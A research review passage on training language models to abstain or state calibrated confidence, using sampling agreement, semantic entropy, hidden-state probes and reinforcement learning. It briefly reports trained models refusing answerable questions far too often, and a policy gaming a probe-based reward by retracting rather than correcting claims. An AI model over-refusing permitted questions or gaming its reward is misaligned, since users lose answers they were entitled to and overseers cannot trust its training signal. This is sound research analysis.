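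With DeBERTa as the judge, the sentence-trained models did worse than the original model in both rows. The method's success on sentences therefore depends on a judge almost nine times the size of the model being trained. The larger model only compares answers with each other and doesn't grade them for correctness, but the method still doesn't quite provide a training signal from the small model alone.

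Most of the gain on familiar sentence-length questions came from SQuAD, where the original model was wrong most often and training lowered its score from 0.588 to 0.543. On BioASQ the difference was 0.001. Training on one dataset could also worsen results on another: a model trained on SQuAD scored 0.223 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.192 before training. This would be expected if the model learned to abstain too readily on hard questions and then met easier ones. Tjandra and colleagues suspect that their small LoRA matrices and 2,000 training questions limited the method, since the models never fitted their training data exactly.

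Semantic entropy did less well in an independent test. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, reimplemented it as a baseline for their own method, which uses agreement as a reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on factual questions from ParaRel, then tested them on ParaRel and three other datasets. Their overall score combines how well a model keeps answering questions it used to get right with how well it abstains on those it used to get wrong. Semantic entropy scored higher than R-Tuning in only two of eight comparisons, both with Qwen on unfamiliar questions.

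After training, the Llama model refused far too often, and the share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 68.4% to 24.0%. With R-Tuning the share fell to 26.3%, so the choice of label probably wasn't the main cause. ParaRel consists of fill-in-the-blank questions about a fixed set of relations, and a model that learns from these alone when to abstain may learn little that applies to ordinary trivia. ParaRel answers are also short, which gives semantic entropy less of an advantage over string entropy. Together, the two papers make semantic entropy a plausible substitute for an answer key, but they don't establish that it works better.

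### Teaching a model to state its agreement

A yes-or-no target discards much of the information in the samples. A question on which six of ten samples agree and one on which all ten agree might both be labeled "answer", though the first deserves far less confidence. Some methods therefore convert agreement into a graded statement of confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses the semantic uncertainty of ten samples to choose how strongly a target sentence should hedge. Other methods have the model write a number, which a developer can later turn into an abstention rule by setting a cutoff.

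In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each training question, they drew ten samples, took the most common answer as the target answer and computed its sampling consistency. They set the target confidence to how often answers with that consistency were correct. If answers with a consistency of 0.8 were right half the time, the model would learn to say 50%.

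That lookup needs an answer key, so they also trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw consistency. These are the results when it trained and tested on the same kind of question:

| Questions | AUROC before | AUROC, raw consistency | AUROC, adjusted with key | Calibration error before | Calibration error, raw consistency | Calibration error, adjusted with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (expert multiple choice) | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
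| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Using the answer key did not reliably change how well the stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. It did cut the average calibration error by 0.27, because a model's sampled answers agree more often than they are right, and a model trained on raw consistency learns to be overconfident. This is encouraging for abstention, since agreement alone was enough to produce the ranking, and a small number of marked answers may be enough to set the confidence level below which the model abstains.

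Fine-tuning barely changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini's answers, as one might expect when the target answers are the ones the model already gives most often. Its improvement at rating its own answers carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on all three sets, AUROC rose by an average of 0.05 on medical, legal and misconception questions, compared with 0.17 on familiar kinds of question. Learning to rate single answers also did not help the model choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Steyvers and colleagues infer that it learned a separate routine for each task rather than gaining general access to one underlying sense of certainty.

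### A failed experiment and its repair

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something similar on a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and at first made its stated confidence worse. Before training, the model answered 57.2% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions correctly but gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, hardly better than chance.

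The information was available inside the model. The entropy of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and linear probes did better at most positions. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.619 at the first layer to 0.837 at the middle layer, both at the last token of the answer. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.805.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and set the target confidence by how many were correct: 5% for none, 15% for one, and so on up to 95% for all ten. He calls this self-consistency, but it measures how many samples match an answer key, not how many match each other. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, their sampling consistency is 1, but Cacioli's target is 5%.

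Before collecting any evaluation data, he publicly filed his plan, which included a rule for when to stop. The plan kept only training questions whose most common sampled answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn falsehoods. After training, the AUROC had fallen from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, which met the condition for stopping.

The filter had removed the examples that Gemma most needed. Gemma got all ten samples right on 963 of the 2,000 questions, all ten wrong on 729, and a mix of right and wrong on the other 308. The filter removed all 729 questions with a target of 5%, and at least 87% of the 1,107 that passed had a target of 95%. A model can fit such data very well by writing "95%" every time, and Gemma was already doing nearly that.

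Cacioli then trained again on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. As a control, he trained another copy on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets among the questions. Its AUROC was 0.501, although it fitted its training data equally well. The improvement therefore came from the match between questions and confidence levels rather than from practice at writing percentages.

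The repaired model almost always chose one of the two extremes of its confidence scale. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct. If a developer withheld every answer except those marked 95%, users would see about 384 right answers and 114 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, compared with 572 right and 428 wrong from the original model. That would remove nearly three quarters of the errors, but also a third of the right answers. The AED, however, gets slightly worse, going from 0.43 to 0.44.

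Some of those right answers disappeared because the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the second version's training data don't explain the drop, because the first version excluded them and lost just as much accuracy, so something else about the fine-tuning must be responsible. The drop also makes the AUROC harder to interpret, because the trained model may partly have learned to give answers that are easier to classify.

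Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal and describes the difference as a loss from compressing ten samples into one. But the 0.999 isn't a realistic ceiling, because it comes from counting correct samples on the test questions, which requires the answer key. The probes are a fairer comparison, and the best of them ranked the original model's answers better than the trained model's words ranked its own answers.

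On MMLU, which was absent from the training data, stated confidence improved less, from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the rise is hard to interpret because the model had also switched to a terser answer format and the shuffled copy gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions. All these results come from one model and one random seed, and they depend on a change that Cacioli made after seeing the first result. The size of the improvement is less certain than the lesson about filtering, which is that a model can't learn when to express doubt from data that contain almost none.

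### Errors that repeat

No measure of agreement can detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name one mutation of a protein on one attempt and a different mutation on the next. The researchers say the method does not help with mistakes a model has learned from its training data, such as common misconceptions.

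Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They counted an error as self-consistent if fifteen samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong standard answer. They then tested several signals separately on errors that vary and errors that repeat, each time mixed with an equal number of right answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROC values were:

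| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors almost by definition, because a repeated error has the lowest possible entropy and a right answer can at best tie with it. The probe does much better, though it was trained on repeated errors identified with an answer key. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) claims that methods based on hidden states also fail fundamentally on such errors. These numbers don't support a claim that strong, since the methods lose accuracy but remain well above chance.

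The problem doesn't seem to go away in larger models. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that errors that vary became much rarer with size, while the number of repeated errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow. All nine models date from 2024, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for current ones.

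Post-training may make models repeat wrong answers more consistently. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones, which repeated false answers as consistently as true ones. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues obtained on models that were all tuned for chat or instructions. The newer study focuses on errors that models made with high confidence, so its cases may be especially difficult. Results for three other instruction-tuned models lie between 0.66 and 0.78. Post-training probably weakens the signal in some cases without destroying it in general.

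Those intermediate results come from *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026). The paper also found that when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered SQuAD questions ten times each, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. Tjandra and colleagues used the same model, question set and number of samples, and their original model was wrong on roughly 59% of SQuAD questions. If the 12% rate applied there too, about 140 of the 2,000 training questions would have kept a false answer as the target. This estimate is rough because the two teams' sampling settings differ, and it is probably low because any threshold above 0.33 also lets through errors with one dissenting sample.

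Fine-tuning reinforces any false answer kept as a target, and the damage could show up on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on TruthfulQA rose from 0.10 to 0.18 after training. But its AUROC also rose, from 0.67 to 0.73, which means its confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than before.

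Li and colleagues try to make repeated errors easier to detect by fine-tuning the model on several paraphrases of each correct answer, so that it varies its wording. After this training, samples tend to differ only in wording when the model knows the answer, but begin to differ in meaning as well when it doesn't. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.705 to 0.749 on SQuAD and from 0.778 to 0.807 on TriviaQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on single answers achieved part of the gain on SQuAD (0.720) and none on TriviaQA (0.775). The improvement is modest, and the method requires correct answers to paraphrase.

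Tan and colleagues instead add a second model, because different models tend to make different mistakes. Of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently answered wrongly, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Their combined probe reads both models' hidden states as they process the answer, which accounts for the rise from 0.79 to 0.87 in the table. Larger second models helped most, and with Qwen2.5-72B the best combination did not use the original model's hidden states at all. The label then no longer reflects the internal signals of the model being trained, and the trainer is again relying on another model's judgement.

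## Ranking answers by what the model appears to know

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one target reply per question, either an answer or "I don't know", and no examples of replies to avoid. Preference training can teach more from the same question because it can rank a right answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. Liang and colleagues were apparently the first to build such rankings partly from a model's own hidden states. Their method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), adapts standard training on human preferences by replacing the annotators with a program called DreamCatcher. The program estimates whether the model knows the answer to each question and ranks its replies accordingly.

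### How DreamCatcher ranks replies

The process starts with about 7,000 English and 7,000 Chinese Wikipedia questions like those used for the probe. The model generates several answers to each. It then receives a second prompt to express uncertainty or admit ignorance, and its reply serves as the abstention in the ranking.

DreamCatcher gives each ordinary answer four scores. Agreement is the answer's average similarity to the model's other answers to the same question. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two answers' embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The probe score comes from the linear probe on the question's last token, which separated known from unknown questions with over 85% accuracy. Word overlap is the share of the reference answer's tokens that also appear in the model's answer. Reference similarity compares the embeddings of the model's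 answer and the reference answer. DreamCatcher normalises the four scores and adds them up, then labels an answer correct if its total is above the median and incorrect if it is below.

The first two questions in this table come from the paper's examples, and the third draws on the same Wikipedia passage as the first. The answers and scores are invented. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the median total is 2.

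| Question | Model's answers | Agreement | Probe | Word overlap | Reference similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film *House Arrest*? | Harry Winer, every time | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Which constellation contains the star cluster M25? | Sagittarius, three times | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| | Scorpius, twice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| In which town does *House Arrest* take place? | A different wrong town each time | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

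Every answer to the first question scores above the median, so DreamCatcher labels the question known and ranks "Harry Winer" above the uncertain reply. This teaches the model not to abstain when it knows the answer. Every answer to the third question scores below the median, so DreamCatcher labels it unknown and ranks the uncertain reply above the lowest-scoring town. The M25 question is mixed, so Sagittarius ranks first, the uncertain reply second and Scorpius last. A trainer who relabels questions for fine-tuning would have to choose between teaching the model to answer this question and teaching it to abstain.

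Because the probe's only input is the question, its score can't change which answer ranks highest, but it can change the question's category. If the probe score for the M25 question were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total for Scorpius would rise to 2.1. DreamCatcher would then label both answers correct and the question known, and the model would no longer learn that Scorpius is worse than abstaining.

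To check the labels, an annotator judged 200 entries without seeing DreamCatcher's verdicts and agreed with 81% of them (86% in English and 77% in Chinese). In English, DreamCatcher accepted nearly every answer the annotator accepted, but about a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong. The published rates imply that it labelled about 55 of the 100 English entries as correct, compared with about 43 for the annotator. The median split makes such errors likely because it fixes the share of answers labelled correct in advance, as do the percentile cut-offs used for the probe. Embeddings can also cause errors, since two sentences that are almost identical except for the town they name may score as similar.

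### From rankings to a trained model

The next step is to train a reward model on the rankings. Liang and colleagues take a copy of the chat model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. For each pair of replies, the optimiser reduces the loss

−ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher than the other reply, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The reward model and the policy start from the same weights, so that the reward model can use the same knowledge as the model it will score. Half of the reward model's training data is general-purpose preferences, to keep it useful for other kinds of request.

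PPO then trains the policy against this reward model. PPO learns only from replies the policy generates, so a policy that almost never abstains would rarely be rewarded for abstaining. For some training questions, Liang and colleagues therefore append the first few tokens of the preferred reply to the prompt. If the preferred reply begins "I'm not sure", for example, the prompt might end with "I'm not", and the policy continues from there. These hint tokens don't count towards the loss.

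Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from the original model, to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Liang and colleagues set this penalty to zero.

### What the results support

The table gives the reward model's accuracy on held-out rankings and each model's scores before and after RLKF. The benchmark average covers eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. All figures are percentages.

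| Model | Reward model, known | Reward model, unknown | Reward model, mixed | TruthfulQA | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat 14B | 82.7 | 87.1 | 77.8 | 43.7 → 49.1 | 53.0 → 56.2 |
| Qwen-chat 7B | 65.7 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 49.1 → 50.3 | 46.8 → 48.5 |
| Llama 2-chat 13B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 60.0 | 21.5 → 20.9 | 38.2 → 38.8 |
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 78.9 | 89.2 | 57.6 | 27.5 → 28.3 | 33.9 → 34.5 |
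| Ziya-reader 13B | 93.5 | 82.4 | 64.5 | 34.8 → 37.9 | 41.7 → 42.2 |

A reward model that always preferred an answer to an abstention would be right on every known question and wrong on every unknown one, so high accuracy on both means the reward model has learned to tell them apart. Liang and colleagues note that it learned this quickly and suggest that it may use the knowledge state already present in the network. It might instead have learned which topics are obscure. Starting the reward model from a different network would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

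Accuracy on mixed questions was much lower for most models, and for Llama 2-chat 7B it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a pair. These are the only questions where the ranking distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one, and they made up at most 10% of the data. The rest train the model to choose between answering and abstaining, as R-Tuning does.

The trained models improved only slightly. Four of the five did better on TruthfulQA, but two of them gained only about a point, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance. The benchmark average rose by 0.5 to 3.2 points. For Qwen-chat 14B, which gained most, nearly two thirds of the rise came from two multiple-choice tests, ARC and WinoGrande. Some of the training questions were also multiple-choice, so practice with the format might explain part of the gain. Still, the average did not fall,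 which is mildly encouraging because preference training often lowers benchmark scores.

None of these numbers measures what the method was meant to teach. The paper does not report how often the trained models abstained, how often they abstained on questions they could have answered, or how many wrong answers they still gave. Liang and colleagues mention that the chat models already expressed uncertainty on some questions they couldn't answer before RLKF, but they give no rates from before and after, so we can't know whether the training changed this.

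It is just as unclear how much the internal signals contribute. Two of the four scores, word overlap and reference similarity, compare the model's answer with an external reference answer. The probe also depends indirectly on the reference, because its training labels were based partly on similarity to it. Only the agreement score would be the same without the reference answers. Liang and colleagues also never train a model with the probe score left out, so the probe might account for most of the improvement or none of it.

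### A second method called RLKF

A few months later, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, gave the same name to a method that uses no hidden states at all. It decides what the model knows by sampling several answers and counting. When a key is available, such as a calculator for arithmetic, the preference pair depends on how many samples are right:

| Right answers among the samples | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
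|---|---|---|
| All | A right answer | An abstention |
| Some | A right answer | A wrong answer |
| None | An abstention | A wrong answer |

When there is no answer key, the researchers use sampling consistency. They rank an answer above an abstention if consistency is above one half, and below it if consistency is lower. If the model never abstained in its samples, they take an abstention from a list of 50 that ChatGPT wrote. They train the reward model first on general helpfulness and then on these pairs. They then use the reward model to train the language model with PPO, this time with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

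Xu and colleagues do report how often the model abstains. They tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on generated arithmetic questions, GSM8K and TriviaQA. They checked arithmetic answers with a calculator, but for GSM8K they used only the questions and relied on agreement among the model's answers. The table compares RLKF with the original model and with a copy trained only on general preferences. All figures are percentages of all questions except reliability, which is the paper's overall score.

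| Test | Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Original | 36.1 | 4.5 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| | General preferences | 27.4 | 31.7 | 40.9 | 49.1 |
| | RLKF | 31.9 | 56.2 | 11.9 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | Original | 24.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 | 26.2 |
| | General preferences | 17.4 | 25.5 | 57.1 | 36.4 |
| | RLKF | 17.0 | 42.6 | 40.4 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | Original | 58.9 | 2.3 | 38.8 | 61.1 |
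| | General preferences | 51.7 | 11.6 | 36.7 | 62.0 |
| | RLKF | 50.1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 71.8 |

On TriviaQA, RLKF removed more than half of the wrong answers and about one in seven of the right ones. It did better on arithmetic, removing four fifths of the wrong answers and about one in eight of the right ones. On GSM8K, where the training pairs came from agreement, the model lost nearly a third of its right answers and still got 40% of the questions wrong.

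### How reliability works

Xu and colleagues define truthfulness as the share of questions the model does not get wrong, so an abstention counts as truthful. Reliability is a weighted average of truthfulness and accuracy:

reliability = α · truthfulness + (1 − α) · accuracy

Truthfulness equals accuracy plus the abstention rate, so this equals accuracy + α · (abstention rate), and each abstention counts as α of a right answer. With α fixed at 0.7, a model maximises its score by answering only when its chance of being right is above 70%. Kalai and colleagues get the same rule from penalties for wrong answers.

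For their main results, however, Xu and colleagues do not fix α. They set it to the share of questions the model answers, *a*, so that the score rewards cautious models for answering more and bold models for abstaining more. The formula becomes

reliability = accuracy + *a*(1 − *a*)

The second term is largest when the model answers exactly half of the questions, no matter which half. Suppose a model can correctly answer 30% of the questions. If it answers only those, it makes no mistakes and its reliability is 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.51. If it also answers another 20% incorrectly, its reliability rises to 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55.

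Abstaining at random can also raise the score. If the original model had answered a random 62.5% of the GSM8K questions, its reliability would have been about 39%, close to the 41.5% that RLKF achieved. The best random policy would reach about 48% on arithmetic and 64% on TriviaQA. RLKF scored well above both, so on those two tests the RLKF model had learned something about which questions to decline.

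The model's behaviour on arithmetic may not reflect much self-knowledge. After training, it abstained on about 4% of additions and 90% of multiplications. This is sensible for a model that gets most multiplications wrong, but the model could do it by recognising the multiplication sign, without any internal sense of whether a particular answer is right.

### Agreement as a source of preferences

Xu and colleagues tested their reward models separately, which gives some idea of how much agreement contributes without an answer key. A reward model trained only on general helpfulness chose the better reply in 51.6% of GSM8K pairs. Adding the pairs labelled by agreement raised this to 53.4%. Adding the calculator-checked arithmetic pairs instead raised it to 57.9%, although they contained no GSM8K questions. Adding both raised it to 67.1%. The agreement pairs therefore added 9.2 percentage points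 when the training data also included verified answers, but only 1.8 when it did not.

Using agreement directly at test time worked better than training on it. Xu and colleagues sampled answers from the original model and withheld those with low agreement, which gave a reliability of 62.3% on arithmetic and 44.6% on GSM8K, both higher than RLKF's. The method took about ten times as much computation per question and needed a separate cutoff for each kind of question.

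Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies to the arithmetic questions. The fine-tuned model had higher reliability on arithmetic than RLKF (61.2%), mainly because it got 52.4% of the questions right. On GSM8K, it abstained on about 80% of questions and answered under 5% correctly. They take this as evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than fine-tuning, but the comparison favours RLKF because, unlike the fine-tuned model, it was also trained on GSM8K questions.

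*Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (2024) gives another reason not to rely only on agreement among sampled answers. In one version of its method, the model samples several answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the one that contradicts the others least over the one that contradicts them most. In the other version, the model writes the preferred answer with the relevant document in its prompt. Models trained with the second version were substantially more truthful. A likely reason is that the most common answer can be a repeated error.

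### Later work on the probe's contribution

No later study seems to have rerun Liang and colleagues' method without the probe score. *UAlign* (2024) reports better results than a baseline called RLKF, but it makes a different change, giving both the policy and the reward model uncertainty estimates alongside each question. According to *KARL* (2026), researchers have since moved towards rewarding each reply's outcome directly, because building preference pairs for abstention takes a lot of carefully prepared data.

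In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the four knowledge states but assign them without a probe. They sample six answers to each question. The model counts as having the knowledge if at least one answer matches the key, and as honest if the semantic entropy is zero. A model that gives the same wrong answer six times therefore counts as lacking the knowledge but honest, whereas Liang and colleagues reserved that state for a model that admits it doesn't know. The reward is a value between −2 and +2 for the question's state, plus one point if the answer is correct. The state's value doesn't depend on the model's reply, so as defined, the reward for an abstention is no higher than for a wrong answer.

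Researchers have also used probes to choose between replies in tasks other than answering factual questions. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), linear probes on hidden states predicted which of two replies annotators preferred. The probes' accuracy ranged from about 58% to 80%, depending mostly on the dataset. Annotators don't always prefer the correct reply, so this doesn't establish that a probe can rank answers by correctness.

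*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison, but it teaches a model to state its confidence rather than to abstain. Qwen3-14B answers each training question 20 times, reasoning first and ending with a confidence between 1 and 100. A linear probe makes its own estimate from the hidden state between the reasoning and the answer, and that estimate replaces the model's stated confidence. For example, the model answered with a confidence of 85 that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow, and the probe lowered the confidence to 66. Xi and colleagues then fine-tune the base version of the model on the edited replies.

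They repeat the procedure twice, changing only the source of the number. One version uses the share of the model's answers to the question that are correct, and the other uses the share that agree with the answer being scored. On datasets absent from the training data, the original model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.542. Training on the probe's estimates cut this to 0.113, a better result than training on the share of correct answers. This is direct evidence that a probe's estimates can be useful as training labels, although the probe itself was trained on 10,000 questions with marked answers.

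The probe was much weaker at choosing between answers to the same question. Its AUROC on such answers was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, no better than counting how often each answer appeared. Giving every answer to a question the same average probe score improved calibration slightly, from 0.113 to 0.099. This suggests that DreamCatcher is right to use its probe to sort questions into known and unknown, and that the three-way rankings for mixed questions must be ordered by something other than the probe.

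## Internal signals as rewards in reinforcement learning

In the methods described so far, the trainer reads the internal signal before the main training begins and uses it to write target answers or rank replies. These labels stay fixed as the model changes, so if it later becomes able to answer a question marked unknown, its target is still "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the trainer can instead compute the signal afresh for every output the policy writes and use it as the reward. The signal must then take little enough compute to be calculated millions of times. Probes meet this requirement, and so does agreement if the training algorithm already samples several answers to each question.

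Many of these methods use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or something close to it. The policy writes a group of outputs for each question, and the trainer gives each one a reward *r*. The advantage of an output is

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The optimiser makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so the effect of an output's reward depends on the rewards of the policy's other attempts at the same question.

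This competition can make abstention too attractive. Suppose a trainer with an answer key gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The policy tries a hard question eight times, gets it wrong seven times and abstains once. The abstention then has an advantage of about 2.6, and each wrong answer has −0.38. Abstention would have the same advantage with a reward of −0.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. According to *KARL*, groups like this dominate what a policy learns about abstention early in training, and can leave it stuck abstaining before it has learned which questions it can answer. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate fixed reward for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy,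 particularly in larger models.

### Probes that grade corrections

Fixed rewards still depend on an answer key, and long replies usually don't have one. A page about a court case can contain dozens of claims, and checking them all takes a person or a model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes to do this checking during training. The team, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open chat model from Google. Earlier work had given some reason to expect probes to work as rewards. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which a linear probe predicted rewards almost as well as a full reward model.

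The probes learned from external labels. Gemma wrote four replies to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another Google model, picked out the checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice. If the two verdicts differed, the team treated the claim as unsettled. The average reply contained 65 claims, of which Gemini found 42 supported and 15 unsupported, and left 8 unsettled. Gemini checked about five million claims in total.

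To reproduce this work, the team trained two probes on Gemma's hidden states. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. When the estimate is 0.7 or higher, Gemma receives the claim in a separate prompt, with instructions to maintain, retract or correct it. A retraction must identify the doubtful detail and withdraw it, while a correction must also supply the right one. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades of more than 600,000 earlier attempts by Gemma, estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded.

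These probes are more complex than the linear classifiers described earlier. The one that locates claims is a four-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, and the other three combine the states of many tokens. The probes' success is therefore weaker evidence that Gemma represents truth in an easily readable form, though this matters little if the aim is just a useful reward.

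During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, and gains nothing by changing how its own hidden states look to a probe. The frozen copy also judges whether each reply is readable and specific. These are the main rules:

| Policy's reply | Reward |
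|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Vague, or mentions the correction exercise | 0 |
| Specific retraction | The probe's estimate minus an adjustable penalty, multiplied by 0.65 |
| Correction that fails a stricter test of detail | The probe's estimate, up to 0.65 |
| Fully specific correction | The probe's estimate, up to 0.95 |

Retractions earn less because they are much easier. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions of unsupported claims succeeded, compared with 15% of its corrections. The penalty rises whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the policy's replies, and the published results show why the team needed it. These are the shares of correctly flagged claims that the policy fixed or properly retracted, averaged over three runs:

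| Training steps | Fixed | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 13% |
| 60 | 3% | 50% |
| 96 | 10% | 21% |
| 360 | 17% | 36% |

By step 60, the policy had learned to earn a reliable reward by retracting claims, and it was correcting slightly fewer than before. The growing penalty then made correcting them worthwhile. An abstention reward can fail in a similar way, because abstaining is easier than finding the right answer.

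Because the published rules include no reward for maintaining a claim, Gemma learned to withdraw claims whenever a probe flags them. Before training, it maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake, but after training it maintained almost none. How often it withdraws a true claim therefore depends on how often the probes wrongly flag one.

### What makes up the 58%

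Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test questions for the whole system, in which the probes keep monitoring the model as it writes. Each time the probes flag a claim, the policy drafts 32 responses. The system selects the action that appears in most of the drafts, then uses the reward probes to pick the best draft of that kind. It adds this correction or retraction to the reply, and the policy continues writing from there.

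The published counts make it possible to follow the reduction from one stage to the next:

| Stage | False claims left per reply | Reduction, in percentage points of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the reply | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims they repair | 7.4 | 13 |

The largest share comes from the effect of a correction on the text that follows it. A model that has just corrected a date doesn't base later claims on the wrong one, and may become more careful in general. Direct repair contributes less because the probes catch only 56% of the false claims (their recall), or about 5.4 of the 9.6 in each reply. Of the claims they flag, 85% are false (their precision). The policy fixes 22% of the false claims caught and properly retracts 36%, which repairs about 3.1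 per reply. It also wrongly changes about 0.9 true claims, so the net gain is about 2.2.

Much of this reduction doesn't require a trained policy. The original Gemma, given the same monitoring probes and allowed to insert its own corrections, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Fine-tuning it on the data used to train the reward probes raised the reduction to 39%, though the team evaluated only one run. Reinforcement learning raised it to about 57% with a single draft per flagged claim, and the 32 drafts added only about one point. Without the probes, the weights trained with reinforcement learning give only the 10% reduction, and fine-tuning gives none.

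A model could also reduce its errors by saying less. The trained policy averaged 63.4 claims per reply on its own, compared with 63.6 for the original, so this doesn't explain the 10% reduction in errors. With corrections placed in the text, the average fell 7% to 59.1, far less than the 45% drop in false claims. The trained policy mostly kept its other abilities. The largest change on ten standard benchmarks was a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, and Gemini rated the trained policy's replies above the original's 50.9% of the time.

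Inserted retractions can also make a reply contradict itself. Asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the policy first corrected a false claim about a raid on a logging operation. In a later retraction, it wrote that it knew of no case by that name, and it then alternated between discussing the case and denying all knowledge of it. The team saw this kind of behaviour in about 3% of replies.

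The method's main attraction is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, gives about $2,500 for the full 360 steps, so the exact saving is uncertain but clearly large. Neither figure for the method appears to include the cost of having Gemini check five million claims beforehand. A developer could spread that one-off expense over many training runs if the probes remain accurate.

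Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels. If it consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes can learn the mistake, the policy can learn it from the probes, and the evaluation will count it as an improvement. The team audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The probes imitate an external judge using information in the model's hidden states, which takes little compute.

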